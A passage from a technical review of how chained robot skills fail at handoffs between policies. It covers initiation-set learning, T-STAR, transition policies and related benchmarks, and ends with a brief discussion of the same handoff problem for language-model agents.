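|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 14.2% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 2.2% | 49.4% | – |
| Zhang, Yang and colleagues, π0.5, two-armed robot | 7.5% | 29.8% | – |
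| Wagh and colleagues, small policies, hard BOSS chains | – | 9.8% | 51.8% |

In the OpenVLA-OFT test, Wang and colleagues placed the arm in a demonstrated pose just before the grasp. The second task succeeded 95.0% of the time when they did this early in the first task, with the scene still nearly untouched, and 49.4% of the time when they did it after the first task was complete. For this model, the changed scene lowered success by about 45 points even with the arm in a good position. On the same benchmark, π0.5 was only about 15 points below its isolated rate. The comparison is rough because the task pairs and arm poses differ, but it suggests that the size of the drop depends on the policy.

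However, bigger models are not reliably more robust. In BOSS, OpenVLA lost 27 points from a single change, while a much smaller vision transformer with about the same original score lost 10. The task also matters. π0.5 recovered well from an arm reset on LIBERO-Goal but poorly with the two-armed robot.

It is still unclear whether a change in what the robot sees harms performance on its own. Wagh and colleagues describe observation-space shift, but each of their resets restored both an object's appearance and its physical position. Only the LIBERO-Goal experiment separated the two, and only for one strong VLA. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that visual changes may hurt narrower policies. The obvious test would be to hide the displaced objects from the small BOSS policies without moving them.

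### Longer chores in BEHAVIOR-1K

Household chores require many handoffs and require the robot to move around. Rui and colleagues tested such chores in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of everyday activities, using the system in which an agent calls π0.5 skills one by one and a vision-language model judges when each is complete.

They first tested most of the skills separately, starting each test from a saved state at the start of the matching segment of a human demonstration. Moving to an object succeeded in 27 of 35 tests, picking up in 28 of 29, placing in a container in 11 of 13, placing on a surface in 6 of 6, and opening a door in 7 of 7. The reported range of 77–100% covers these five skills. Turning on a switch succeeded in 7 of 8 tests and closing a door in 4 of 6. These rates are imprecise because there were so few tests. A skill with a true success rate of 70% would succeed in six out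 of six tests about 12% of the time.

The agent then attempted ten chores, three times each. On average it completed 19.5% of the steps in the reference plan. It reached 50% when turning on a radio, which had a four-step plan, but completed no steps when hiding Easter eggs. In one round of ten chores, the only chore it finished was turning on the radio.

The researchers scored the isolated tests and the chores differently, so subtracting 19.5% from the isolated rates does not give the handoff loss. In the isolated tests, a vision-language model judged success and people reviewed its decisions. In the chores, one person compared the videos with the reference plan and gave no credit for other valid ways of doing the job. A third standard, the simulator's check of the final state, determined whether a whole chore was complete.

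Long plans also tend to fail without any handoff loss, because the chance of failure compounds with each step. The isolated skills succeeded in 90 of 104 tests overall, or 87%. If every step succeeded independently at that rate and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 45% of these ten plans on average. The actual figure was 19.5%, even though the agent could retry failed steps, so compounding doesn't explain the whole shortfall. But the unexplained gap, between 45% and 19.5%, is much smaller than the gap between 87% and 19.5%.

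Rui and colleagues sorted the failed attempts from one round by the reasons the vision-language model gave:

| Assigned cause | Failed attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | The robot reached the object but failed to grasp it (31), operate it (15) or place it properly (12) |
| Finding the target | 37 | The target was out of view, or the robot went for the wrong object |
| Readiness | 35 | The robot stopped too far away for the next skill |

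Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's failure judgments against the images and agreed that 20 of 21 were real failures, but they did not check the causes. The counts also depend on the model's criterion for readiness. When the robot only had to reach the right area, the model reported 23 readiness failures. When the target had to be within arm's reach, it reported 35, and the agent made 99 attempts to move to a target instead of 74. The stricter criterion also allowed the agent to finish the radio task, because it made the robot move closer.

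Only the readiness failures are obviously handoff failures. Rui and colleagues attribute all three groups of failures to the handoff because the same skills did well in isolation. Their explanation is plausible for grasping, which failed once in 29 isolated tests and 31 times in the chores. But a robot in a bad position can fail the same grasp repeatedly, so the 31 failures may come from far fewer bad handoffs.

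The 37 failures to find a target involve a viewing problem that the tabletop experiments could not reveal. A robot that drives around and opens doors can lose sight of the object it needs next. The image may look ordinary but lack the information the robot needs, so the robot has to turn its head or move to find the object.

### Why tests from restored states miss the loss

Saved demonstration states can be used to test individual skills at large scale. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divided 10,000 BEHAVIOR-1K demonstrations into 235,492 skill segments. To test a policy on a segment, the software restores the scene from that point in the demonstration and gives the policy the instruction. The simulator then checks whether the policy reaches the goal within twice the time the human took. On 500 demonstrations kept out of training, π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills and GR00T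 N1.7 completed 42.5%.

These rates are far below the 87% that Rui and colleagues found for π0.5 in the same simulated world. Picking up objects, which succeeded in 28 of their 29 tests, is among the weakest skills in Behavior-Skill. The models were trained differently, the tests covered different skills, and a simulator that checks exact conditions may be stricter than a model that looks at images. An isolated success rate is hard to interpret without its scoring rule, and a handoff loss calculated from two different rules is even less informative.

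Behavior-Skill measures how well a receiver does from states that human demonstrators left, which are also the kind of states it learned from. This is the first term in the formula for handoff loss. The test does not measure the second term, success from states that another policy leaves. The restored scenes contain side effects of earlier steps, such as open doors, but a person left the scenes that way, usually with the robot standing in a sensible place and the next object within reach.

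Every test in Behavior-Skill starts the policy from a good pose, so two policies could get the same score and behave very differently in a chain. One might work from any pose the previous skill leaves the arm in, while the other fails whenever the arm is 20° off.

Ma and colleagues compare their results with full runs of three chores. For making microwave popcorn, π0.5 completed 75% of the skills from restored states but scored 10% on the full chore. The figures were 80% and zero for washing a baseball cap, and 69% and zero for cooking hot dogs. These gaps don't show how much performance is lost at handoffs, because independent failures could produce much of the difference. The popcorn chore has eight skills, and if each independently succeeded 75% of the time, all eight would succeed in only 10% of runs. The same numbers would also fit a policy whose skills fail because of the handoffs.

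Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out the dependencies between consecutive skills. The same software could measure them by letting a policy perform the preceding skill, saving the state whenever it succeeds, and starting the next skill from there instead of from the state a human left. The goal check and time limit would stay the same.

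## Learning which states an agent can start from

Each time a simulator runs a receiver from a state that a sender left, it produces a labeled example consisting of the starting state and whether the receiver succeeded. With enough examples, a model can learn to estimate p(s), the receiver's chance of success from state s, even for untested states. The initiation set then contains every state where p(s) exceeds a chosen threshold T. Roboticists use such estimates to give the sender a goal, decide when it should stop, and choose the next skill.

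### Building a chain backward from the goal

The designers of the ping-pong robot arranged its controllers by hand, working backward from the final goal. Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, had an agent learn both the policies and the regions where they work. Their algorithm, skill chaining, has four steps:

1. The agent explores until it reaches the task's goal. It then creates an option that terminates at the goal and trains the option's policy with a bonus for getting there.
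2. It runs the option from various states and records which runs succeed. These records train a classifier, a model that sorts states into those from which the option succeeds and those from which it fails.
3. Once the classifier has settled, the set of states it accepts becomes a new target. The agent creates another option, which terminates on entering that set.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until one of the sets contains the state where the task begins.

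As with the ping-pong robot, the receiver's initiation set is the sender's termination condition. If the plate push works only when the drawer is closed, the preceding option ends only once the drawer is closed.

Konidaris and Barto tested the algorithm on Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a bouncing ball around obstacles into a hole. Four numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position and two for its velocity. When an option reached its target within 250 steps, every state along the way became a positive example. When it didn't, only the state where it started became a negative example. Because a small change in the ball's path can make it miss the target, they also limited the finished set of starting states to those close to a positive example.

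Over 100 runs, agents that used skill chaining were clearly ahead of agents without options by the 50th attempt at the task. Agents that received finished options from earlier training did well from the start, so the options themselves explain the gain. The experiment measured total reward, which doesn't show how often an option failed when it followed another. The agents could also choose single actions instead of an option, and sometimes did so where the option's policy was poor.

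Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, replaced the simple models in this algorithm with neural networks, which can control a walking robot through its joint torques. The agent also trained the classifier in two stages. After one to ten successful runs, depending on the task, it drew a boundary around the last states of those runs, without using any failures. It then ran the option from inside the boundary and refitted the classifier to the successes and failures. After a fixed number of attempts, it froze the classifier and made the accepted states the next option's target. In three of the five test tasks, this refinement lasted one attempt or none.

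Deep skill chaining outperformed a single neural policy on all five tasks. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key and carry it to a lock, but gets no reward for picking up the key. The chain still included fetching the key, because the last option works only if the agent has it.

A person still chose which state variables the classifier received. For the key task, these were the agent's position and whether it had the key. A classifier cannot detect an open drawer unless its variables include the drawer's state. The policies also kept training after the classifiers were frozen, so a learned set of starting states could become outdated.

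### Why the labels become outdated

Learning a skill's initiation set is an ordinary classification problem once the skill's policy is fixed. It is much harder while the policy is still improving, as Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*.

Each label records whether an old version of the policy succeeded from a given state. Early in training, a drawer-opening skill may fail from a pose that it could handle a day later, but the failure stays in the training data. Discarding old examples wastes data, and it is unclear what the age cutoff should be.

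Early failures also tend to perpetuate themselves. Once the classifier rejects a pose, the agent stops running the skill from there, so the policy gets no practice and the classifier gets no new labels. Initiation sets therefore shrink easily and rarely grow. Accuracy alone can hide this problem, because a classifier that rejects every state may be perfectly accurate if the skill fails everywhere for lack of practice.

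Giving a whole run a single label also loses information. Suppose the arm grips the handle correctly and then slips. Labeling every state in that run as a failure includes the good grip, even though other runs succeeded from it. Konidaris and Barto had partly avoided this by labeling only the first state of a failed run as a failure.

### The initiation value function

Bagaria and colleagues' remedy is the initiation value function, V(s), which estimates the probability that the current policy will reach the option's target from state s within a time limit. It learns from single steps, without waiting for the run to end. Klissarov and colleagues give the update for a step from s to s′ as

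V(s) ← V(s) + α[g(s′) + (1 − g(s′))V(s′) − V(s)]

where g(s′) is 1 if s′ is in the target and 0 otherwise, and α is a small step size. If V(s) is 0.3, V(s′) is 0.8 and α is 0.1, then V(s) rises to 0.35. It rises even if the run fails later, because V(s′) reflects other runs that passed through s′ and succeeded.

Steps recorded under an old policy also remain useful after the policy changes, because pulling a handle from a given grip moves the drawer the same way whichever policy chose the pull. The full method estimates a value for each action. When it learns from a recorded step, it evaluates the next state using the action the current policy would choose there.

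Reinforcement learning already trains a value function for the policy, but that function estimates future reward on whatever scale the designer chose, so a value of 140 is hard to compare with a threshold. V(s) is easier to compare because it is a probability.

The researchers also used V to repair the ordinary classifier. Each example gets a weight

w(s) = Y·V(s) + (1 − Y)(1 − V(s))

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If a pose once led to failure but V now puts its chance of success at 0.8, the old failure has a weight of only 0.2. This helps only if V itself is roughly right, since a mistaken V will discount labels that were correct.

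To stop the set from shrinking, they added a bonus B(s) and accepted any state where V(s) + B(s) > T. One version of the bonus is c/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has run the option from that state. With c = 0.5, the bonus is 0.25 after four runs and 0.05 after a hundred. The other version measures how much V(s) has changed recently, which directs practice to states where the policy is getting better or worse.

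Two tests compared predicted with actual success from many starting states, one in a small grid of rooms and the other on the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. V and the weighted classifier were more accurate than a plain classifier, and the policies trained with them succeeded from more states. The plain classifier became less accurate as the policy improved and the accepted set stayed small.

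In another test, a simulated arm learned to open a door, flip a lever and move a sliding knob, starting each attempt from one of 250 poses in contact with the object. Most poses worked for the door, so choosing at random did about as well as any method. For the lever and the knob, only the weighted classifier consistently led to success rates above 50%. Yet all the methods ended up about equally accurate on these tasks and differed more in how many starting poses the finished policy could handle, which suggests that the main benefit was better practice. The bonus was less reliable. Adding it to the plain classifier greatly improved results on the lever but seriously hurt them on the door.

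The last test was a maze for a simulated walking robot. Deep skill chaining had previously solved it with classifiers that received only the robot's position, but failed when the classifiers received all 30 state variables. It succeeded with all 30 when it used either of the new methods, so at least in this maze, nobody had to choose in advance which variables determine whether a skill can start.

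### Transition feasibility in Sequential Dexterity

Learning an accurate initiation set doesn't ensure that the sender ends inside it. *Sequential Dexterity* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained the sender to end there, using a robot hand with 16 joints. The hand's main task was building with toy blocks, which takes four skills: searching a box for the right block, orienting it, grasping it and inserting it into the structure.

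The skills were first trained in order, each starting from the successful end states of the one before. This trains the receiver on the states it will start from, but it doesn't reward the sender for ending in states that make the receiver's task easier. The grasping skill was rewarded for lifting the block with any grip, although some grips make insertion very difficult.

For each receiving skill, they therefore trained a transition feasibility function, F. Its input is the last ten observations before the handoff, because a single one may not reveal how fast the block is moving. Its training label is the total reward that the receiver goes on to collect. They then retrained the sender with the reward

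λ₁ × (its own reward) + λ₂ × F(last ten observations)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The process runs backward through the chain. The insertion skill's F taught the grasping skill to hold blocks with their studs facing up. The researchers then measured how much reward the retrained grasping skill earned from different starting states, fitted an F for it, and used that to retrain the orienting skill.

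The formulas don't specify whether the reward counted for the grasping skill includes its added feasibility term. If it does, F gives the orienting skill information about both later skills. If it includes only the reward for lifting, the orienting skill learns what suits the new grasp but gets no direct information about insertion.

While the robot works, the software uses the same functions to choose the next skill. It divides each F by a threshold based on the reward of successful runs, so a score above 1 means the skill is ready to start. It checks the skills from last to first and runs the first one that qualifies, much as the ping-pong robot did. This lets the robot go back a step after a mistake or skip a step that is already complete. If no skill qualifies, the robot restarts the task.

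The table gives simulated success rates for the block task and for a second task, in which the hand picks up a tool and turns it to a usable position.

| Method | Blocks | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 46% | 60% |
| F receives one observation instead of ten | 38% | 57% |
| T-STAR, which trains senders to match the receiver's start states | 19% | 37% |
| Forward training only | 16% | 32% |
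| The policy's own value function in place of F | 8% | – |

Giving F fifteen observations did not further improve performance on the block task (44%). The full method averaged 56% on the five kinds of block it had trained on and 30% on three new kinds. It reached 53% on one of the new kinds and about 20% on each of the other two.

Allowing up to three switches between skills raised success by more than 30 points. That gain is larger than the method's lead over T-STAR on the block task, so retrying may account for much of the improvement. But a difference in the number of retries can't explain the results on a real robot, where every method could switch up to ten times. The full method placed single blocks in 22 of 40 trials, compared with 8 of 33 for T-STAR, and stacked two blocks in 5 of 15, compared with none of 13.

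### When the next skill succeeds and a later one fails

The difference between these estimators matters most when a state suits the next skill but not the one after it. Suppose the orienting skill can leave a block with its studs facing up or sideways. A sideways block is slightly easier to grasp, but insertion usually fails with the resulting grip.

| Estimate for the grasping skill | Studs up | Studs sideways |
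|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grasp succeeds | 85% | 95% |
| In the initiation set, if the threshold is 80%? | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that insertion then succeeds | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that both succeed | 76.5% | 9.5% |

A yes-or-no set does not distinguish between the two states. The grasp is more likely to succeed when the block is sideways, but the task as a whole will then probably fail. Only the value over all remaining skills reflects this.

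These results depend on counting any lifted block as a successful grasp. In skill chaining, a grasp would count as successful only if it ended inside the initiation set for insertion, so the sideways block would fall outside the grasping skill's own set. Building the chain backward thus lets a yes-or-no set take later skills into account. When skills are trained separately, each with its own definition of success, their sets don't account for later skills. Even a backward chain loses information at every threshold. If each of three remaining skills is only known to succeed at least 80% of the time, the guaranteed chance that all three succeed is 51%.

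Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared such estimates in *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot*. In their simulated peg-transfer task, one surgical arm picks up a block and hands it to another arm, which places it on a peg. A high-level policy chooses a target for each skill so that the skill ends in a high-scoring state. The researchers varied what the score estimated and measured success on this task and a similar one with a peg board.

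| What the score estimates | Peg transfer | Peg board |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the end state belongs to the target set | 66% | 64% |
| The same, for all remaining handoffs | 76% | 78% |
| Success of one subtask | 61% | 60% |
| Success of the whole task | 85% | 82% |

Results varied by 4 to 10 points between training runs, so the small gap between set membership and subtask success could be chance. The whole-task score's lead over the subtask score is too large to be chance. In one group of runs with middling scores, the handover worked but left the block at an angle that made it impossible to place on the peg.

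### What each estimate needs in data

Demonstrations alone can provide a crude set of starting states. Pang and colleagues define a skill's ready states as every robot state in its demonstrations before the robot begins the task itself. This requires no test runs, but it doesn't measure how often the skill succeeds from those states, which may be why moving the robot to a demonstrated starting pose fixed so few of their laboratory skills. The set also includes only the robot's state, so it omits facts about the surroundings, such as whether a drawer is open.

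Learning a yes-or-no set of starting states requires some runs in which the receiver succeeds and some in which it fails. Estimating the probability of success takes more runs, because an 80% success rate measured in 25 runs has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If few test runs are practical, it may be enough to find one good starting state. *Experience-Guided Initiation Search for Learned Skills in Skill Composition* (2026) describes a search, within a fixed number of trials, for a reliable starting configuration, such as where a mobile robot should park. The search can measure success on one skill or on the full sequence.

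Learning a value over all remaining skills requires experience with the rest of the chain, and the value applies only to that chain. Ten skills can form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples without repeating a skill. Software can avoid testing them all by combining estimates for single skills. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes that each skill comes with a function that scores its actions and a model that predicts the state the skill will leave behind. If the scores are success probabilities, a planner can predict where the grasp will leave the block, look up the chance of insertion from there, and multiply it by the grasp's chance of success. If the predicted end state is wrong, the result will be wrong.

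### Unfamiliar states for the estimator

An estimator is most useful when the sender leaves an unusual state, but it probably has little data on such states. If it was trained only on the receiver's isolated tests, it faces the same distribution shift as the receiver and can still give an unusual state a high score. Testing the receiver from states that real senders leave reduces the problem, but only for the senders and side effects included in the tests.

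A low estimate is also ambiguous. Klissarov and colleagues point out that it can mean either that the skill fails from a state or that the agent has too little data about that state. Skill-chaining agents can estimate this uncertainty separately, then use it optimistically when deciding whether to run an option and cautiously when choosing targets for the preceding option. If the estimate is 0.6, the uncertainty is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, an agent already in the state runs the option, because the true chance of success could be as high as 0.9 and the attempt will provide data. But the agent doesn't make the state a target for the preceding option, because the chance could be as low as 0.3. The optimistic rule makes sense in training, where a failure does little harm, but a robot holding something fragile should probably use the cautious one.

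Training a sender to maximize an estimate also risks leading it to states where the estimate is high only because it is wrong. Chen and colleagues' procedure offers some protection because, while retraining the sender, it keeps running the receiver from the sender's latest end states and updating F with the results. Freezing F before retraining the sender would have left such errors uncorrected.

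Errors can also arise on the way to a good starting state. In *ReinforceGen* (2025), a network predicts the pose from which a skill should start, and a motion planner moves the arm there. In an assembly task, the skill's success rate dropped sharply as the researchers added more noise to the predicted pose. The network can refine its prediction as the wrist camera gets closer to the object, but a poor early prediction sends the arm along an unfamiliar path, and the images from that path make the next prediction less accurate. The researchers therefore include states along the planner's paths in the network's training, labeled by a teacher network with access to additional information.

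## Training agents so that their end and start states match

Knowing where a skill succeeds is also useful for training. Researchers have used this knowledge to widen the range of states the receiver can start from, to steer the sender toward better end states, and to train a bridging policy that moves from the sender's end states to states where the receiver can succeed. In the formula for handoff loss, widening the receiver's range raises p on the sender's end states, and steering the sender changes ρ. A bridging policy replaces the sender's end states in ρ with its own.

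Which repairs can work depends on whether the task requires the part of the handoff state that causes the problem. When the robot opens the drawer before pushing the plate, its arm doesn't need to stay at the handle, so the drawer skill could learn to pull the arm back, or a bridging policy could do it. But if the open drawer is in the way and has to stay open, neither repair can clear the path, and the plate-pushing skill has to learn a way around the drawer.

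### Widening what the receiver can handle

In *Learning to Dress*, Clegg, Yu and colleagues (2018) taught simulated characters to put on a T-shirt and a jacket. Dressing takes very different movements, such as grasping the edge of a shirt and pulling on a sleeve, so they trained a separate policy for each part. To match each policy's starting states to the end states of the one before, they ran the earlier policy once it was trained, recorded where it ended, and trained the next policy from there.

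Training each receiver on its sender's end states is forward training with one policy per skill instead of one per time step. It brings the handoff loss close to zero almost by definition, because those end states become the receiver's usual start states. The chain can still fail often, since some of those states may be hard to recover from.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that the method works less well on longer chains. A policy that succeeds from more starting states also tends to produce more end states. A robot can scatter other furniture parts across the table and still attach the leg it was holding, and the next skill must then start from that arrangement. Suppose each skill can leave a different loose part in any of three places, and no later skill moves it back. The second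 skill faces 3 arrangements, the third 9 and the fourth 27. Many of these may be harmless because the parts are out of the arm's way, but the range of states to learn still grows at every handoff.

### Steering the sender with T-STAR

T-STAR, a method from Lee, Lim and colleagues, trains each receiver to handle a wider range of starting states and rewards each sender for ending in states that suit the receiver. They tested it on two pieces of simulated IKEA furniture, a table with four legs and a chair that takes four assembly steps. The policies received the exact positions of all the parts instead of camera images. The arm returned to its starting pose after each step, so the mismatch came from the furniture, not the robot's body.

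Each policy first learned its own step, with the parts up to 2 centimeters and 3 degrees away from their standard positions. Its reward combined the simulator's reward for progress with an imitation reward from a network trained to distinguish the robot's behavior from 200 demonstrations by a scripted controller.

The policies then trained as a chain. The training loop repeatedly goes through the skills, and for skill i it works as follows:

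1. It starts 80% of the runs from states in which skill i − 1 successfully ended. The other 20% start from the usual states, so that the policy doesn't forget how to handle them.
2. It runs skill i. If the run succeeds, the software saves the first state as a good start and the last as an end state.
3. It trains a discriminator, D_i, to output 1 for good starts of skill i and 0 for end states of skill i − 1.
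4. It updates the policy of skill i with the reward

λ₁ × (simulator reward) + λ₂ × (imitation reward) + λ₃ × D_{i+1}(end state)

The last term uses the next skill's discriminator, and the policy receives this term only when it completes its own step. The researchers set λ₃ to 10,000.

The discriminator learns by minimizing

E_start[(D(s) − 1)²] + E_end[D(s)²]

where the first average is over the receiver's good starts and the second over the sender's end states. If a state makes up a share a of the good starts and a share b of the end states, the best output is a/(a + b). A state that is equally common in both groups therefore scores 0.5, even if the receiver always succeeds from it.

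D can still favor states from which the receiver is more likely to succeed, even though it is not a success probability. In the simplest case, the receiver practices only from the sender's current end states, and a is proportional to b × p(s) because only successful runs add a good start. D's best output is then p(s)/(p(s) + p̄), where p̄ is the receiver's average success rate. If p̄ is 60%, a state with a 90% chance of success scores 0.60 and a state with a 30% chance scores 0.33.

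The table gives the average share of the assembly that each method completed. Attaching one part counts as 25%.

| Method | Table | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 3% | 4% |
| Imitation reward only | 0% | 0% |
| Simulator reward only | 9% | 14% |
| Both rewards, one policy | 21% | 22% |
| Fixed-length skills learned from the demonstrations | 5% | 3% |
| Policy sequencing (widening only) | 63% | 77% |
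| T-STAR | 90% | 89% |

Compared with policy sequencing, which is Lee, Lim and colleagues' version of the dressing method, T-STAR raised the share of fully assembled tables from 59% to 87%. For chairs the share rose from 0% to 56%, because policy sequencing learned the first three steps but not the last. (The chair figures for policy sequencing don't quite agree. An average of 77% would require at least 8% of the chairs to be complete.)

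Lee, Lim and colleagues also plotted 300 end states of the chair's third skill at each of four points in training. As they had predicted, the end states spread out under widening alone as the policy learned to handle more starts, but they drew closer together with T-STAR. The plots cover only this one skill.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the added reward. T-STAR started its practice runs from recorded end states, while policy sequencing sampled its starting states from a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) fitted to the end states. A Gaussian can produce states that never occur. For example, if a loose part always ends up on the left or right of the table, many of the sampled states will have it in the middle. Results also varied a lot between the five training runs, especially for policy sequencing on the table task, where the standard deviation was 28 percentage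 points.

T-STAR's advantage over forward training was much smaller in the Sequential Dexterity experiments.

### Choosing end states that suit the whole chain

T-STAR evaluates an end state only by whether it suits the next skill. Huang and colleagues, whose surgical robot passes a block from one arm to the other, chose end states by the success of the whole task. They also left each skill unchanged after training it on its own subtask.

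This is possible because each skill takes a target as part of its input, for example the position where the block should end up. The policy that picks these targets, called the chaining policy, relies on a value function, which learns how good each choice is from the rule

value of a target = reward during this subtask + value of the state where it ends

The only reward comes at the end of the task, when the block is on the correct peg, so a pickup that leads to a failed placement loses value even if the handover worked.

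Three simulated tasks compared the method with T-STAR:

| Task | Subtasks | T-STAR | Value-informed chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg transfer | 3 | 68% | 85% |
| Peg board | 3 | 65% | 82% |
| Board with a sliding door | 4 | 45% | 57% |

The original T-STAR code made no progress on these tasks, perhaps because the reward was so sparse. Huang and colleagues rebuilt its central idea inside their own system, so the table compares two ways to score an end state more than it compares the published algorithms. Value-informed chaining also took about 4 to 6 more steps per successful run. The robot sometimes kept making small adjustments after a subtask was complete, which improved the starting state for the next one.

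On a real surgical robot, movements generated in the simulator completed the peg transfer in 16 of 20 trials. One failure began with a slightly rotated block. The chaining policy would have had trouble preventing this by choosing a different target, because the targets specify positions but not the block's rotation.

If the skills are frozen, the chaining policy can steer the sender only to end states it can already reach, and it can't train the receiver to handle new start states. If the receiver can't start from any of those end states, one of the skills has to change or an intermediate step has to connect them.

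### A third policy between two skills

In *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) kept the skills frozen and trained transition policies to make short connecting movements. Before a skill starts, its transition policy takes control for up to 100 steps to bring the robot into a state from which the skill will work. It also determines when to stop.

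The obvious reward is whether the next skill succeeds, but this gives the policy very little to learn from. If every attempt fails, all of them look equally bad, even if one ended much closer to a usable state. The researchers therefore trained a proximity predictor, P(s), alongside each transition policy. Its training labels come from the outcome of the next skill:

- If the next skill succeeded, a state on the way to it gets the label δ^k, where k is the number of steps that remained and δ is slightly below 1. With δ = 0.95, a state ten steps away gets 0.60 and a state where the skill can start gets 1.
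- If the next skill failed, every state in the transition gets 0.

At each step, the transition policy receives the change in P as its reward, and at the end it also receives the final value of P. A movement that raises P from 0.2 to 0.5 is therefore rewarded immediately.

The predictor is unreliable at first and gives high scores to unfamiliar states, so the transition policy learns to reach them. When the next skill fails from those states, they enter the training data with the label 0 and their scores fall.

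In one test, a simulated arm had to pick up a block five times in a row, with a new block appearing after each success. The same skill was both sender and receiver, yet the second pickup almost always failed because the first left the arm in an awkward pose. The table gives the average number of successes in this and five other tasks.

| Task | No transition policy | Rewarded only for the next skill's success | Rewarded with the proximity predictor |
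|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up blocks (up to 5) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.84 |
| Catching blocks (up to 5) | 1.00 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| Tossing a ball and hitting it at a target | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Walking back and forth | 1.02 | 1.69 | 3.33 |
| Walking and jumping over hurdles | 0.49 | 1.73 | 3.14 |
| Walking, jumping and crawling | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.90 |

The predictor made little difference to catching. Lee, Sun and colleagues believe this is because the catching skill works from many states, so random movements often lead to one of them. Picking up has a narrower range of good starts, and without the predictor the arm never learned to do it twice. A single policy did better at jumping hurdles, clearing 4.13 on average, but it trained five times as long with a hand-designed, eight-part reward.

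A transition policy also has to find a usable state by exploration, which is difficult if the sender stops far from one. Lee, Lim and colleagues add that the method fails when something outside the robot has to change. Yang and colleagues object that, in their example of the potato in the bowl, a transition policy could restore the familiar scene by taking the potato out, which would undo the previous skill's work.

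Re-homing is in effect a hand-written transition policy, and it has the same limitation, since it moves only the arm.

### What recent robot work keeps and replaces

Researchers still train agents from the sender's actual end states. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) used this method in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* to teach a simulated arm to reach for, grasp and lift a cube without demonstrations. Once a skill had succeeded in at least 95% of its test runs in three consecutive evaluations, they ran it 500 times and saved the simulator's complete state at each success. The next skill's practice runs started from states drawn at random from this pool. Because the previous skill had actually reached these states, the method avoided the unreal ones that a Gaussian can produce.

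They later froze the picking and lifting skills and trained only a placing skill to make the robot stack cubes. However, they compared the whole chain with a single policy that had different rewards and action limits, so the comparison doesn't show how much training on end states contributed.

In a second experiment, an agent walked through four rooms, and all the handoff states could be listed in advance from the layout of the doorways. One skill took the agent to the square in front of a doorway, and another took it through the doorway from that square, whichever way it was facing. The chain reached the goal in 55.5% of runs on new layouts. If each skill succeeded 95% of the time, as in training, even the longest direct route, with five skills in a row, would succeed 77% of the time. Covering the handoff states well evidently wasn't enough, though the new layouts may also have caused failures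 within the skills.

*SCALAR* (2026) combines widening and steering without a discriminator. A language model proposes skills for a survival game, such as collecting iron or making a stone pickaxe, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each. To practice a new skill, the agent first runs the skills that lead up to it, so practice always begins from their real end states. Earlier skills also get credit for the rewards that later skills collect. As a result, the iron-collecting skill learned not to rush toward the ore when doing so would get the iron but leave the agent badly hurt next to an enemy.

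The agent keeps training all the skills in the chain together, because the earlier ones would otherwise get worse while training concentrates on the later ones. Long chains therefore take a lot of training, since the agent has to repeat more and more skills it already knows before it can practice the new one.

Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, steer the sender without any further training. Their policies are diffusion policies, which can propose many different short action sequences for the same situation. Near the end of a subtask, the software does the following:

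1. It samples several action sequences from the sender.
2. It predicts the pose in which each would leave the robot.
3. It measures how far each pose is from the nearest starting poses in the receiver's demonstrations.
4. It executes the sequence that ends closest, observes the result and repeats the procedure until the robot is close enough or a time limit runs out.

On three real tasks with a robot hand, such as unscrewing a nut and putting it in a container, the full system succeeded 27% of the time. The skills for precise contact succeeded 65% of the time on average. A chain of three skills that each succeed at that rate would also succeed about 27% of the time, so weak skills may explain many of the failures.

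SkillWeave's distance measure covers the wrist, arm and hand but not the objects. The method can therefore bring the hand into a familiar pose, but it cannot detect that a drawer is in the way. It also assumes that a demonstrated start is a good one, which the laboratory-robot experiments give reason to doubt.

Widening the range of states a skill can start from is harder for VLAs that learn by imitation, because someone has to demonstrate what to do from a bad starting state, while a reinforcement learner can practice from it and find out what works. Rui and colleagues expect that more human recordings of the usual kind would add examples from states their household skills already handle, without covering the states where they fail. They call for demonstrations that start from the states where the robot's own skills end, but they haven't tested training on them.

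Extra training data gave disappointing results in BOSS, but that doesn't count against this proposal, because the data contained neither real end states nor new movements. Whether adding both is enough for a VLA is still untested.

### Whether language-model agents train for handoffs

All three repairs have a counterpart for language models. A receiver could train on tasks that another model has half finished. A sender could get part of its reward from the receiver's success, as in SCALAR. A separate model could learn to turn the sender's transcript into a note the receiver can use, with the receiver's success as its reward.

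However, no published experiment appears to have trained language-model agents in one of these ways and measured the effect on the handoff. A better team score after training several agents together would not show that the handoff loss had fallen, because each agent might simply have become better at its own part.

A clean test of widening would compare two copies of the same receiver. One would train on tasks it had started itself, and the other on tasks a different model had started. Both would get the same number of tasks and the same kind of information passed on. Each copy would then take over new tasks from that other model and do some tasks from the beginning. If the second copy did better only after a handoff, the training would have reduced the mismatch. If it did better on both kinds of task, the training would have made it a stronger agent overall.

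This experiment would be easier than the robot version in one respect, because software can copy files and transcripts exactly, so a thousand training runs can start from the same interrupted task. However, most developers can't retrain the commercial models they use and can only change the models' inputs.

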